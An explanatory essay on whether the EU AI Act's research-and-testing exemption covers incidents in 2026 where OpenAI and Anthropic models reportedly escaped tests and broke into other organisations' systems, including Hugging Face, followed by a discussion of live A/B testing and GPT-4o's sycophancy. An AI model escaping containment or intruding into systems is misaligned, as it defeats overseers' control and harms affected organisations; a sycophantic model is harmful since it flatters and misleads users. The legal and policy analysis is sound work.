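Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

This became a practical question after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. In September, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that legal experts doubted how far the EU's powers reached. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Commission's AI Office had sent formal requests for information after finding that the documents the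 companies volunteered were insufficient.

An OpenAI model escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, affecting customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes a Euronews report on whether the EU's AI Act applies when a model escapes during development or testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters never foresaw such escapes. Scannell considered it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. A Commission official agreed that the EU wouldn't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that it becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

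The exception for real-world testing doesn't clearly settle the matter. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Anthropic's tests were supposed to be simulations, so an accidental escape doesn't fit this definition well. If Scannell is right, the Act gives more protection to people who agree to take part in a planned test than to outsiders whom a test reaches by mistake.

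The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December 2026. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that proceedings could begin that month or in January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Bloomberg's sources suggested that, despite the exemption, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

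### Whether to test on users at all

The case for live testing is that some harms appear only when people act on the answers they get. OpenAI expects its tests to miss some problems, especially gradual ones such as a change in tone, and relies on real use to find them. Skipping the small test also protects no one if the company intends to release the version anyway. In the example above, giving the candidate to everyone at once harms 200 people before the first evening, while the 1% test harms 26 in all.

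The GPT-4o update supports this argument less than it may seem to. Its sycophancy became obvious in use only after the release to everyone. The A/B test exposed users to the model and gave false reassurance, while some of the expert testers had noticed a problem before the launch. A specific offline test for sycophancy might have caught it without exposing any users. Live testing can still find harms that nobody has thought to test for, but an A/B test can do this only if someone investigates complaints and unusual conversations as well as comparing ratings.

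Critics of live testing can also object that most users don't know they are in a test and can't refuse. An optional early phase like the one OpenAI proposed would answer this objection, but the sample would be less representative. A small test on ordinary users seems easy to justify when the possible harms are mild and reversible, since those users would otherwise get the same version a few days later with less evidence behind it. It is much harder to justify when one session could do permanent damage, because testing on a small share of users doesn't lower the risk to each person in the test. Even a small share can include many people, since one per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 was 5 million.
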